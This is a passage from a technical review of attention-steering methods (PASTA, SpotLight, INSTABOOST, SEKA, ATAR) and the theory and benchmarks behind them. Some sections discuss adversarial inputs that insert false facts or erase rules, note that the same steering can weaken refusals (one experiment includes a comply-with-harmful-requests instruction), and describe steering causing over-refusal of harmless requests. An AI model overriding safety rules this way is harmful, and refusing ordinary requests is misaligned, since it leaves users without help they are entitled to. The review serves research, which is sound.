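The left side is what one competing rule contributes. In the example with $\mu=10$, steering reduces it from 1 to 0.36, well below 2/3. Xue and colleagues' rounding step then reduces it to about 0.07, so the model effectively loses the detail. This is how the theory describes over-focus. Two harmless rules with the same conclusion would together contribute 0.71, which is above 2/3, so the model would keep the detail. This suggests that over-focus should first affect details that the prompt gives only once.

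In this example, the largest multiplier that still lets a single harmless rule take effect is 3.5. At that setting, inserting a false fact takes a strength of exactly 1, the same as an ordinary rule. The two strengths match because the condition for keeping harmless context and the bound on overriding influences place opposite requirements on the same quantity, $\mu/(mM+k)$. If an ordinary rule from the context can still add a true fact, a misleading rule of the same strength can add a false one.

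The proof assumes that someone chooses $\mu$ large enough for the condition to hold. This is possible when building the reasoner from scratch, but raising $\mu$ makes overriding proportionally easier. Anyone steering a finished model has to work with the value that training produced.

Guardieiro and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why SpotLight can crowd out the user's question. They prove that if its target for the instruction's attention mass is too high, harmless rules can't add new facts. With eight competing rules and $\mu=10$, a fact supported by one harmless rule is lost once the instruction's mass passes 0.47. INSTABOOST with a multiplier of 10 raises the mass to 0.71 in the same example, so it loses the fact too. The failure depends on the instruction's final mass, regardless of the method used. The proof also assumes that SpotLight reaches its target, but SpotLight's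 published formula falls short of it.

Emphasizing an instruction that doesn't apply can also cause over-focus. Suppose a system prompt has two rules about medical questions and the user asks about cooking. In the theory, the bias $B=\log M$ must stay below the gap $\lambda$ so that inapplicable rules still rank below applicable ones. With a gap of only 3 and eight applicable competing rules, a multiplier of 10 would raise the two medical rules' share from about 1% to 11%. A refusal rule could then influence answers to harmless requests, which is one way steering might produce over-refusal.

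### A test on a small trained model

Guardieiro and colleagues checked these predictions on the kind of small model that Xue and colleagues had trained. It has the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but with only one layer and one attention head. Each of its training puzzles has 32 rules, six of which form a chain that the model must follow from one starting fact.

They added competing input designed to cause each kind of failure and gradually increased its strength. With a larger bias $B$, it took more of this input to make the model forget a fact or skip a rule. The input meant to insert false facts never did so reliably, with or without steering. Instead, it made the model's answers depend less and less on the rest of the input, and a larger bias slowed this effect. Without competing input, accuracy fell only from 99.6% at $B=0$ to 99.3% at $B=2.5$ (a multiplier of about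 12).

This supports the direction of the predicted effect, but Guardieiro and colleagues did not test its predicted size. In the first step of these puzzles, three rules apply alongside one proof state, so the theory predicts that $B=2.5$ makes facts about nine times harder to erase, before counting the competing input itself.

The small loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. The puzzles contain rules and a starting fact, but no separate user text. If the bias covered all the rules, there was no harmless competing rule for it to suppress, so the theory predicts no over-focus. A better test would leave some necessary rules outside the emphasised span and measure when the model stops using them.

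### Does this describe a large language model?

The theory assumes that attention is sparse, with nearly all of it on the few rules that apply. Attention in large models is often sparse. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) finds that in texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens hold 80% of the attention mass. But sparse attention may not be on the rules, since much of it can go to an uninformative first token.

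Better evidence comes from studies that trace how models solve logic puzzles. *A Implies B* (2024) identifies heads in Google's Gemma-2-9B that use the question to locate the relevant rule and put much of their attention on it, while other heads process the facts. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the heads that match a rule's conditions are in the middle layers, and that a few heads are responsible for most of the rule selection.

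Large models therefore seem to do something like the theory's rule matching, but they spread the work across specialised heads in several layers, whereas the theory puts it in one head. INSTABOOST steers every head equally, so if a head that fetches facts also gives the instruction some attention, boosting the instruction there takes attention from the facts. The evidence is also limited to tidy problems. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds specialised heads working in stages, but it analyses only puzzles that the models solved and leaves open whether the pattern holds for longer chains or natural phrasing.

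Emphasis is also harder to maintain in longer texts. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if attention logits stay within fixed limits, the weight on every token must shrink towards zero as the text grows. According to *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), attention stays concentrated on a few tokens only if the gap between their logits and the rest grows with the logarithm of the length. A text ten times as long needs a gap about 2.3 larger. Xue and colleagues' construction has the same restriction and works only up to a maximum length fixed in advance.

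The theory also gives every rule the same scale $\mu$, so attention translates directly into influence. In a real model, a token's effect also depends on its value vector. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) scale the value vectors of the instruction and of conflicting text instead of their attention weights. Changing one token's value vector doesn't change the other tokens' contributions in that head, so this can strengthen an instruction without weakening harmless context. They also point out that boosting attention to an instruction doesn't guarantee that the instruction will outrank a conflicting one.

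Propositional rules are a poor fit for many instructions. They can't express "all" or "some", as Xue and colleagues acknowledge, or matters of degree such as "answer sadly". Exceptions are even harder to express. Under "refuse medical questions, unless the user is a doctor", learning that the user is a doctor should remove the conclusion "refuse", but this logic treats losing a fact as an error. Ordinary rules also don't conflict, so "answer in French" and "answer in English" would both become true. To get a direct conflict, the theory lets competing text contribute negative values, which Xue and colleagues call a simplifying assumption.

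Xue and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern in larger models. In GPT-2 models trained on the crafting task, attention to a rule fell when added text made the model ignore that rule, dropping from 0.95 to 0.30 in one layer. It also fell in most layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, although that test used only 15 handmade prompts. For each layer, they recorded the highest attention weight that any head gave to any token of the rule, so the figures may not represent the average head. They call the link between their theory and large models "only correlational".

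### The same boost for refusing and complying

None of the three results depends on the instruction's content. In the example, an instruction to decline medical questions and an instruction to answer every question both rise from 0.20 to 0.71 of the attention and become equally hard to override. The theory therefore predicts that whoever chooses the span can use the same multiplier to strengthen or weaken refusals. Guardieiro and colleagues included an instruction to comply with harmful requests in their experiments.

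The theory doesn't cover refusals that come from safety training, since Xue and colleagues consider only rules written in the prompt. An instruction to comply would have to overcome that training as well as the competing text, and the formulas don't estimate how hard that is.

A fixed multiplier also applies equally to harmful and harmless requests. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) instead make an instruction's strength depend on the request. They run the model with and without a safety instruction and compare the vectors that enter the feed-forward network at the last token of the request. They then adjust the instruction, by adding text or changing its token vectors, so that it has a large effect on harmful requests and almost none on harmless ones.

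Dherin and colleagues started with an ordinary one-sentence safety instruction. On Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, it cut the success rate of harmful requests from 26.5% to 13.8% but raised over-refusal from 11.6% to 19.6%. They report that some of their adjusted instructions improved both figures. They have not compared these instructions with attention steering.

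## Tests of instruction following and use of context

The theory predicts that emphasizing an instruction strengthens its influence but can weaken the influence of details that the answer needs. Most experiments measure only how often a model obeys the instruction or uses the marked fact. Fewer check whether the rest of the answer gets worse, and it was severely degraded in one of PASTA's highest-scoring results.

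### PASTA's original tests

Zhang and colleagues tested PASTA on LLaMA-7B and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Neither had any training in following instructions, and both are far behind current models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. There were four tasks:

- Read a short biography and give the person's occupation in JSON. PASTA emphasised the instruction.
- Replace "she" and "he" with "they" in a biography, and give the person's occupation. PASTA again emphasised the instruction.
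- Choose the person's occupation from 28 options. PASTA emphasised the biography's first sentence, which mentions it.
- Answer a question about a fact that, according to the prompt, has changed. PASTA emphasised the new fact.

LLaMA-7B averaged 67.29 out of 100 with a plain prompt and 73.45 with few-shot prompting (three worked examples in the prompt). With PASTA, it averaged 95.46 when head profiling included the task under test and 85.89 when profiling used only the other three tasks. GPT-J averaged 59.65 with few-shot prompting, and 85.22 and 77.80 with PASTA under the same two profiling conditions.

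The paper's main reported gain for LLaMA-7B is 22 points, from 73.45 to 95.46. It depends on 1,000 labelled examples of the task being tested, whereas few-shot prompting used three. The gain of about 12 points on unfamiliar tasks is a better guide to what a user could expect from a ready-made profile.

In the last two tasks, the emphasised text contains the answer. LLaMA-7B gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in more than 98% of cases with either profile, so PASTA gets a model to use a sentence that someone has already picked out. These tasks don't test whether PASTA helps when nobody knows which sentence matters.

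The JSON task has separate scores for valid formatting and for the correct occupation. With PASTA, GPT-J produced valid JSON 91.50% of the time, up from 28.83%, but its occupation score fell from 25.09% to 18.63%. The last column below is the occupation score divided by the formatting score.

| GPT-J on the JSON task | Valid JSON | Correct occupation | Correct share of valid JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
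| Plain prompt | 28.8% | 25.1% | 87% |
| Few-shot prompt | 84.2% | 72.7% | 86% |
| PASTA, heads that help on all four tasks | 91.5% | 18.6% | 20% |
| PASTA, heads chosen for this task alone | 85.7% | 79.4% | 93% |
| PASTA, heads that help on any of the tasks | 72.6% | 64.9% | 89% |
| PASTA, first set of heads, reworded instruction | 77.5% | 68.1% | 88% |

GPT-J followed the emphasised instruction but failed to use the biography correctly, which is consistent with over-focus. Steering other heads or rewording the instruction avoided most of this failure, but that sensitivity also makes the failure hard to predict. LLaMA-7B had a milder version. With a profile from the other tasks, valid JSON rose from 60% to 88% while correct occupations fell from 55% to 49%. Checking only the format would have shown a large improvement in both models.

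Li and colleagues point out that the original pronoun metric can reward an empty answer, and they replaced it in their own tests. Zhang and colleagues discarded results with very repetitive text, which probably removed some of the worst cases.

### Instructions that a program can check

Venkateswaran and Contractor compared PASTA with SpotLight on seven newer models trained to follow instructions. Their main benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts, each with one to three instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or avoiding a certain keyword. They had another language model rewrite the prompts to put the instructions in a separate list, then emphasised that list. Their scores therefore shouldn't be compared with ordinary IFEval results.

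The table gives the share of prompts for which a model followed every instruction.

| Model | No steering | PASTA | SpotLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

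SpotLight added about 8 percentage points on average and PASTA about 1. The two largest models gained 9 and 6 points from SpotLight, so the benefit persists in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to PASTA, because Venkateswaran and Contractor steered 75 heads in every model, regardless of size, whereas Zhang and colleagues tuned the number of heads. But a method that needs retuning for every model and task is less useful, and IFEval's constantly changing instructions are a hard case for a fixed set of heads.

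ManyIFEval has 1,000 prompts with ten instructions each. With SpotLight, Llama 3.1 8B followed 69% of the individual instructions, up from 59%, but it followed all ten in only 23% of prompts, up from 16%. Because SpotLight preserves the ratio of attention between instructions, a model that favours the first instruction over the seventh will still tend to do so.

The average relative gain in fully correct prompts was about 18% on IFEval and 34% on ManyIFEval. The 26% that Venkateswaran and Contractor report seems to be the average of these two figures. The relative gain is larger on ManyIFEval mainly because the starting scores are low.

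They also built a test of 300 conversations, each starting with five instructions that apply to all five of the user's requests. Accuracy fell over the conversation by an average of 18.2% without steering and 9.3% with SpotLight. Granite 3.1 8B improved most, with its drop shrinking from 22.1% to 6.3%. This fits SpotLight's design, since the instructions' share of attention tends to fall below the target as a conversation grows.

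ComplexBench tests less mechanical requests, such as writing a speech in a given role, tone and structure. SpotLight helped most with structure, including output formats, templates and punctuation. It gave small improvements in word choice and some in topic, style and sentiment, but did not help with requirements such as being helpful or supportive. Attending more closely to a format instruction can help a model comply because the instruction specifies what to write, whereas "be helpful" gives almost no detail.

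To check for side effects, Venkateswaran and Contractor used a reward model, a program trained to imitate human preferences, to choose between steered and unsteered answers. On IFEval, ManyIFEval and ComplexBench, it chose the SpotLight answer in 49 to 58% of cases, depending on the model. SpotLight at a target mass of 0.1 therefore doesn't seem to damage ordinary answers much, but at an extreme target, their example output from Qwen2.5 7B was incoherent.

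### Changed facts and long documents

Li and colleagues repeated three of PASTA's tasks, with the corrected pronoun score, on Qwen3 models from Alibaba and Gemma 3 models from Google. For PASTA they report the best of three configurations. These are the results for one model from each family, in percent:

| Model and task | Plain prompt | Bold marks | PASTA | SEKA | AdaSEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
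| Qwen3-8B, changed facts | 39.0 | 56.2 | 92.7 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, occupations | 76.1 | 80.6 | 86.3 | 88.7 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, pronouns | 98.0 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 99.7 |
| Gemma3-4B, changed facts | 55.0 | 57.6 | 78.4 | 98.0 | 98.7 |
| Gemma3-4B, occupations | 89.9 | 91.0 | 82.6 | 92.4 | 92.9 |
| Gemma3-4B, pronouns | 41.3 | 38.9 | 67.4 | 81.5 | 93.8 |

Newer models still make errors on the changed facts, and every steering method helps a lot. Qwen3-8B handles the pronoun task almost perfectly without steering, so the task no longer distinguishes between the methods for that model. On the same task, PASTA lowered Gemma3-12B's score from 93.9% to 68.5%, whereas SEKA raised it to 97.7%.

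SPA, which changes output logits instead of attention, produced very different results. It raised Gemma3-12B's score on changed facts from 45.3% to 93.8% but cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on occupations from 76.1% to 37.0%. Emphasising the same text through logits instead of attention can therefore have the opposite effect on a task.

How much SEKA's learned directions matter seems to depend on the model. When Li and colleagues replaced them with random ones, Qwen3-8B still got 96.1% of the changed facts right, compared with 99.1% with the learned directions, but Gemma3-12B's score fell from 98.9% to 63.1%. A random projection tends to stretch a key, which enlarges its attention logits, so crudely amplifying the marked words may be nearly enough for Qwen3-8B on this task.

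Long documents are a more realistic test of how well a model uses context. Language models often find information at the beginning or end of a long text but miss it in the middle. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer to a question. Using SEKA to emphasise roughly the fifth to the twenty-fifth passage raised accuracy in the middle from the lowest of any position to the highest. PASTA generally did worse than no steering.

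Emphasising all 30 passages with SEKA was much less useful, and in some cases made the problem in the middle slightly worse. Equal emphasis gives the model no new information about which passages matter. To make accuracy more even across positions without losing much at either end, Li and colleagues had to restrict SEKA to between 41 and 48 of Qwen3-8B's 288 sets of keys and values. A user would also need some reason to expect the answer in the middle.

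### Over-focus and fluency collapse

Guardieiro and colleagues tested whether steering helps a model adopt an assigned emotion or persona. In the emotion tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to answer 50 questions, such as which river is the longest, as if it felt anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. A classifier decided whether each answer expressed the assigned emotion. In the persona tests, the model had to answer as if it sought power or wealth, either in its own words or by choosing from a list.

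A language model judge also rated fluency from 0 (incoherent) to 2 (nearly perfect). The table shows averages over six emotions and four persona tests. The last two rows are activation steering methods. DiffMean adds the average difference between the model's internal vectors for examples with and without the desired trait, and Linear adds the direction that best separates the two sets of vectors.

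| Method | Emotion success | Emotion fluency | Persona success | Persona fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 69.3% | 1.76 | 86.0% | 1.84 |
| PASTA | 82.3% | 1.81 | 88.5% | 1.78 |
| SpotLight | 92.7% | 1.42 | 79.0% | 1.75 |
| INSTABOOST | 88.0% | 1.74 | 92.5% | 1.78 |
| DiffMean | 52.7% | 1.20 | 1.5% | 1.88 |
| Linear | 27.0% | 1.00 | 58.0% | 1.70 |

INSTABOOST has the best balance here. It clearly improves on a plain instruction for emotions, but its gain for personas is small, and the 95% confidence intervals slightly overlap. On a second model, Gemma-7B, INSTABOOST raised the success rate in the emotion tests from 89% with the plain instruction to 99%.

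Activation steering tends to fail by making the text incoherent. When asked to define art in a sad voice, the model gave a coherent answer with DiffMean at a strength of 0.4. At 0.6, it repeated phrases about loss, grief and sorrow until the sentence stopped making sense. The judge scored this answer 0 for fluency and 0 for relevance, which measures whether the answer addresses the question.

SpotLight failed on the same question by over-focusing. At a target mass of 0.2, the model's answer contained many sighs but still described art. At 0.4, the answer described only the model's own sadness. The fluency score stayed at 1, but the relevance score fell from 2 to 0.

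Guardieiro and colleagues suggest that the two failures differ because activation steering can push a model into internal states it never encountered in training. Attention steering is more constrained because a steered head still produces a weighted average of value vectors that the model computed from the text. The sentences are therefore usually coherent, but the average may contain very little information from the question.

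The division isn't clear-cut, because SpotLight's fluency was below 1.4 for four of the six emotions and only 1.04 for sadness. The sadness score is close to 1, the lowest average fluency that Guardieiro and colleagues allowed when they chose each method's strength.

They did not require a minimum relevance when choosing the strength. An answer that ignores the question can still pass the emotion classifier and read fluently, so both scores can miss over-focus completely. They report relevance through curves and a few scored examples instead of averages. SpotLight's relevance falls steeply as the target rises on the curves for sadness and power-seeking answers, while INSTABOOST's declines only slightly. The art example uses an extreme setting, since they tuned SpotLight only up to 0.3, and Venkateswaran and Contractor use 0.1.

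The difference may come from heads that normally put little attention on the instruction. If a head gives the instruction 0.001 of its attention, SpotLight with a target of 0.4 raises that share to about 0.29, while INSTABOOST raises it only to 0.02, even with a multiplier of 19. Some of these heads presumably attend to the question, and SpotLight diverts part of that attention to the instruction.

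Models steered with INSTABOOST can also stray from the question. In one published example, a model is instructed to sound sad and asked about the longest river. With INSTABOOST, it laments the emptiness of the world and names no river before the excerpt ends. With the instruction alone, it is just as gloomy but names the Nile.

### All heads or a few?

Zhang and colleagues found that steering every head of LLaMA-7B made it worse at the JSON task than no steering. Steering more heads improved compliance with the format, but beyond some point the occupations and the fluency got worse. They recommend steering 50 to 150 heads.

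Venkateswaran and Contractor got nearly the opposite result with SpotLight on Llama 3.1 8B. Steering a single head in a single layer, or all the heads of one layer, often did worse on IFEval than no steering. Steering one head position across all layers helped, and steering every head in every layer worked best.

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, provide the most dramatic evidence for choosing heads carefully. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. They showed the model six-panel comic strips, asked about each panel in turn, and recorded how much attention every head paid to that panel. The 100 highest-scoring heads, out of 1,152, attended to whichever panel was being discussed, and kept doing so when the model narrated the whole strip.

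To test whether these heads control the description, Gandikota and Bau forced their attention onto one panel and asked a general question about the strip. Another language model judged which panel the answer described. Across 500 new strips, with each panel used as a target, the answer matched the target 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. Making the same change to 100 random heads did not redirect the answer, and making it to all 1,152 heads reduced the output to junk.

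Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in steering strength. PASTA raises a head's attention mass on the target from 0.05 to 0.84, INSTABOOST raises it to 0.51 at its highest multiplier of 20, and SpotLight raises it to just below 0.1. Gandikota and Bau used an infinite bias, which in principle makes the affected heads attend only to the target panel. When they applied it to every head, the model could no longer attend to the question or its own previous words, which would explain why its output stopped making sense.

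The purpose of the steering also matters. SpotLight supports an instruction that the model already partly follows, and many heads may contribute to that. Gandikota and Bau wanted to override the model's choice of what to describe, so they needed the particular heads that control it. They found that the effect levelled off well before the bias became infinite, so a weaker intervention on the 100 heads would have worked.

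Still, strength is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Li and colleagues' test with random directions, Qwen3-4B scored 93.1% on the pronoun task without steering, 90.4% when they edited only the heads that SEKA selects, and 42.0% when they edited every head. None of these studies ran the cleaner experiment of holding the average attention mass on the span constant and varying only the number of heads that supply it.

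### Emphasis in the text itself

Steering should at least beat the free alternatives of writing words in capitals, marking them as bold or repeating them.

Putting quotation marks around the JSON instruction reduced LLaMA-7B's valid output from 60% to under 5%. Asterisks also reduced it, but by less. Marking a sentence in the biography, however, slightly helped the model choose an occupation, and with asterisks its accuracy rose from 87.4% to 90.6%. The marks may have confused the model mainly when they surrounded an instruction it had to carry out.

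Newer models can make better use of such marks. Bold marks raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on occupations from 85.2% to 90.9%, above PASTA (88.5%) and SEKA (90.3%) and slightly below AdaSEKA (91.2%). When tested with a contradictory fact, Qwen3-14B improved only from 37.6% to 45.5% with bold marks, while SEKA reached 98.9%. Gemma 3 models responded less to bold marks.

Repeating the instructions is a strong baseline for long conversations. In Venkateswaran and Contractor's five-turn test, accuracy fell by about 20% when the instructions appeared only at the start and by about 5% when the user repeated them at every turn. SpotLight did better than the unsteered model even without repetition, and adding repetition helped further. Someone who uses a model through a website could get much of the benefit by repeating the instructions.

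Capitalising words in a prompt can test whether drawing more attention to them also improves answers. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* tested nine text models and four vision-language models, changing only the letter case of the prompt. The text experiments emphasised the correct answer, which was located using the benchmark's labels. In all seven text models that lack a separate reasoning phase, capitalising the answer against lowercase text increased attention to it.

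Capitals that pointed to the right answer sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, and alternating capitals (wRiTtEn LiKe ThIs) could make answers worse. In the vision-language models, capitals in the prompt mostly drew attention away from the image and towards the text, a side effect that resembles over-focus.

This is a reason not to treat a rise in attention as a success in itself, but it doesn't contradict the gains from steering. The study averaged attention over all heads and layers, so the increase could have occurred in heads that contribute little to the answer. Capitals also change the tokens, which steering does not. A model may process "FRENCH" as several unfamiliar fragments and "French" as one common word, which could cancel any benefit from the extra attention.

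Capital letters had less influence on the text models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* attributes this to the reasoning, which restates the problem in the model's own words and so leaves out the original capitalization.

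## Tests on reasoning benchmarks

A model can find every fact it needs and still combine the facts wrongly, so better scores on tests of changed facts or output formats don't show that attention steering improves reasoning. *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Hongxiang Zhang, Yuan Tian and Tianyi Zhang, 2025) introduced a method called ATAR and reports the most extensive test of reasoning. ATAR beats several prompting techniques on most of the paper's benchmarks. However, some of its gains almost disappear in stronger models, and nearly all of its results come from changing output logits rather than attention weights.

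### Attention drift

As a model writes out its reasoning, each step adds tokens that can take attention away from the question. If a head attended evenly to all tokens, a 100-token question would receive 0.5 of the attention mass after 100 tokens of reasoning and 0.01 after 9,900. Real heads don't attend evenly, but a growing text can still reduce the question's share when the question's attention logits stay the same.

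*Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (Lei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the logits fall as well. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B solved 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and a larger model marked the five to seven most important conclusions in each solution. The researchers then inserted blank filler between these conclusions and the final answer, which increased the distance by up to 40%. The average attention logit from the answer to the conclusions fell by 19.2% in Qwen3-8B's last layer, but by only 3.3% in the last layer of Gemma-4-31B that can attend to the whole text.

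These percentages are hard to interpret because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If a logit falls by 19.2% from 5 to 4.04, the token loses 62% of its weight relative to tokens whose logits stay the same, but if it falls by 19.2% from 0.5 to 0.404, the token loses only 9%. The experiment shows that distance lowers the logits, but not how much attention the conclusions lose.

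Repeating the conclusions gives better evidence that access to them matters. When Lei and colleagues added the conclusions to Qwen3-8B's full reasoning, the average probability of the correct answer rose from 0.512 to 0.545. With the conclusions alone, which shortened the text from 16,731 tokens to 236, the probability was 0.387. When the researchers kept the conclusions but replaced the reasoning with random tokens, it was 0.127, so a large amount of irrelevant text can lower the probability even when the important conclusions are present.

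They use a simple model to explain why accuracy can fall when reasoning gets too long. If each of $N$ steps is correct with probability $p$ when all earlier conclusions are accessible, and $\Phi(i)$ is how accessible they are at step $i$, then the chance of a correct answer is

$$A(N)=p^N\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Phi(i)$$

In the full version, $p$ also varies with $N$. With $p=0.99$ and perfect access, all 20 steps succeed 82% of the time. If access is multiplied by 0.999 at each step, the success rate drops to 66%. If the language model restates its conclusions often enough to keep access at 0.999, the rate is 80%. This benefit follows almost directly from the assumption that access falls with distance, so these figures aren't evidence of how serious drift is in practice.

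InsightReplay has the model pause, summarise its conclusions and add the summary to the text. Doing this three times raised accuracy in all 24 combinations of six models and four benchmarks, by an average of 1.65 points. The method needs no access to the attention calculation, which makes it a natural alternative to steering.

### How ATAR steers a chain of reasoning

ATAR prompts the model to write its solution in JSON, with each plan step followed by the reasoning that carries it out. The emphasised span changes as the model writes.

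1. While the model writes a plan step, ATAR emphasises the original question.
2. While the model carries out that step, ATAR emphasises both the question and the current plan step.
3. ATAR sets the steering strength from the model's confidence in the tokens of the current step, and steers harder when confidence is low.
4. The model moves to the next plan step, which replaces the previous one in the emphasised span.

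Confidence is the harmonic mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the $n$ tokens it wrote:

$$p_{\text{harmonic}}=\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}1/p_i}$$

For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63, but the harmonic mean is 0.25. A single low-probability token can therefore trigger strong steering. Zhang, Tian and Zhang treat such a token as a possible sign of drift, but it could also reflect a choice between two good wordings. Steering is also weak when a model misinterprets the question but still assigns high probabilities to its tokens.

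In one example, the model had to identify who "her" refers to in "The secretary came to the analyst's office and helped her to book a flight." With the plan format but no steering, Llama 3.1 8B reasoned that "her" must refer to the subject of the sentence, and concluded that the secretary helped the secretary. With steering, it correctly chose the analyst, but its explanation was still poor. It called "her" a possessive pronoun and asserted without justification that it refers to the analyst.

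Another question is whether the language of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines has its roots in English. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, a model wrote that the official language is English and the local creole is based on English, then discussed the creole's cultural importance and answered "No". With ATAR it answered "Yes". The "No" looks more like drift, since the reasoning already contained the necessary facts before it moved away from the question.

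### Results against prompting

Zhang, Tian and Zhang tested six models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on six benchmarks:

- GSM8K has word problems from school arithmetic.
- AQuA has algebra questions with five possible answers.
- MATH-500 has 500 competition problems.
- StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated facts.
- T4D asks which action makes sense given what the people in a story know.
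- BIG-Bench Hard is a varied collection, from which they used six tasks.

The tests compared ATAR with four prompting methods. Chain of thought asks the model to reason step by step. Plan-and-Solve+ also asks for a plan. Re-reading gives the model the question twice. Tree of Thoughts has the model generate several lines of reasoning and evaluate them as it goes.

ATAR had the best score in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Two of the four losses were on BIG-Bench Hard, for which the paper gives the number of correct answers in each task. The table converts these into percentages of the 1,365 questions.

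| Model | Chain of thought | Plan-and-Solve+ | Re-reading | Tree of Thoughts | ATAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.1 | 40.5 | 38.0 | 41.3 | 50.5 |
| Phi-4-mini 4B | 60.5 | 59.6 | 61.4 | 51.7 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.3 | 71.0 | 75.8 | 69.8 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5 | 51.7 | 54.6 | 50.5 | 58.5 |
| Phi-4 15B | 72.1 | 68.4 | 74.9 | 64.1 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 72.8 | 71.8 | 75.7 | 73.6 | 74.4 |

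The paper's largest reported improvement, 15.39 points, matches the gain over chain of thought for Llama 3.2 3B in this table. The gain over the best prompting method for that model is 9.2 points. Llama 3.1 8B also improves clearly. For the other four models, ATAR got between 17 fewer and 14 more answers right, out of 1,365, than re-reading, which gives the model the question twice. Re-reading is therefore about as good as ATAR for those models on this benchmark, and much easier.

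Results also varied widely between tasks. With ATAR, Llama 3.1 8B solved 128 of 250 logical deduction problems, up from 67 with chain of thought. But it correctly answered only 160 of 250 questions about dates, down from 182, while re-reading raised that number to 190. The deduction problems require the model to track several constraints at once, so a plan and a clear view of the question plausibly help most on tasks like these.

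Results on the mathematics benchmarks are stronger. With ATAR, Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K rose to 83.93%, from 77.03% with chain of thought. That is 91 more correct answers out of 1,319, too many to attribute to chance. Most tests used models compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which can harm long reasoning. When Zhang, Tian and Zhang repeated MATH-500 without compression, ATAR still beat chain of thought, by 52.2% to 46.8% on Llama 3.1 8B and by 90.4% to 81.6% on Qwen3 4B.

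ATAR was slower than chain of thought on four of the six models and slightly faster on the other two, including Llama 3.1 8B. On Phi-4-mini, ATAR took 42 seconds per task, compared with 26 for chain of thought. Tree of Thoughts took about four times as long as ATAR.

### Separating the plan from the steering

ATAR changes both the format of the solution and the emphasis, so comparing it with chain of thought can't show which change helps. The table gives results for two models as the parts are added one at a time. "Static" steering emphasises only the question, at a constant strength, throughout the solution.

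| Model and benchmark | Chain of thought | Plan only | Plan and static steering | Full ATAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.1 | 83.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AQuA | 50.8 | 53.1 | 48.0 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, T4D | 26.8 | 35.3 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BIG-Bench Hard | 49.5 | 52.8 | 53.6 | 58.5 |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 84.5 | 78.8 | 84.3 | 88.0 |
| Phi-4-mini, AQuA | 61.8 | 58.7 | 62.6 | 68.5 |
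| Phi-4-mini, T4D | 39.5 | 38.8 | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| Phi-4-mini, BIG-Bench Hard | 60.5 | 57.4 | 60.8 | 62.4 |

The plan alone improves Llama 3.1 8B's results on all four benchmarks and provides more than half of the total gain on T4D. Phi-4-mini does worse with the plan alone on all four, perhaps because writing JSON distracts a small model from the problem. Much of steering's effect on Phi-4-mini therefore offsets the loss from the plan. On GSM8K, steering adds 9.3 points to the plan's score, but ATAR beats chain of thought by only 3.5.

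The comparison does not include steering attention towards the question during ordinary chain of thought, so it cannot show whether Phi-4-mini needed the plan.

Steering improves on the plan alone in every row of the table, and also on MATH-500, where Phi-4-mini rises from 55.4% to 62.6%. Some of the other gains are too small to mean much. Llama 3.1 8B's improvement on AQuA, from 53.1% to 55.5%, amounts to six more correct answers out of 254. On StrategyQA, Phi-4-mini scores 68.6% with the plan alone and 68.7% with full ATAR.

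The choice of span made a large difference. When Zhang, Tian and Zhang emphasised only the current plan step, Llama 3.1 8B's score on AQuA fell to 40.9%, about ten points below chain of thought, and Phi-4-mini's fell to 50.0%, almost 12 points below. Over-focus could explain these drops, because a plan step such as "set up the cost equation" describes what to do but leaves out the numbers, which are in the question. Emphasising every earlier plan step as well as the question was less harmful, but still worse than ATAR on both AQuA and T4D.

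These results are some of the best evidence that ATAR's gains come from the emphasised content. Emphasising the plan step alone did not help, as it should have if any disturbance of the model's output improved its score. A further test would be to emphasise a random earlier passage of the same length.

ATAR's results also depend on how it sets the steering strength, which raises doubts about the method's reliability. With a fixed strength, Llama 3.1 8B scored 47.6% on AQuA, lower than with chain of thought. Replacing the harmonic mean with a geometric mean, which is also sensitive to low values, led to only one fewer correct answer on AQuA but lowered the T4D score from 40.0% to 35.3%, the same as without steering.

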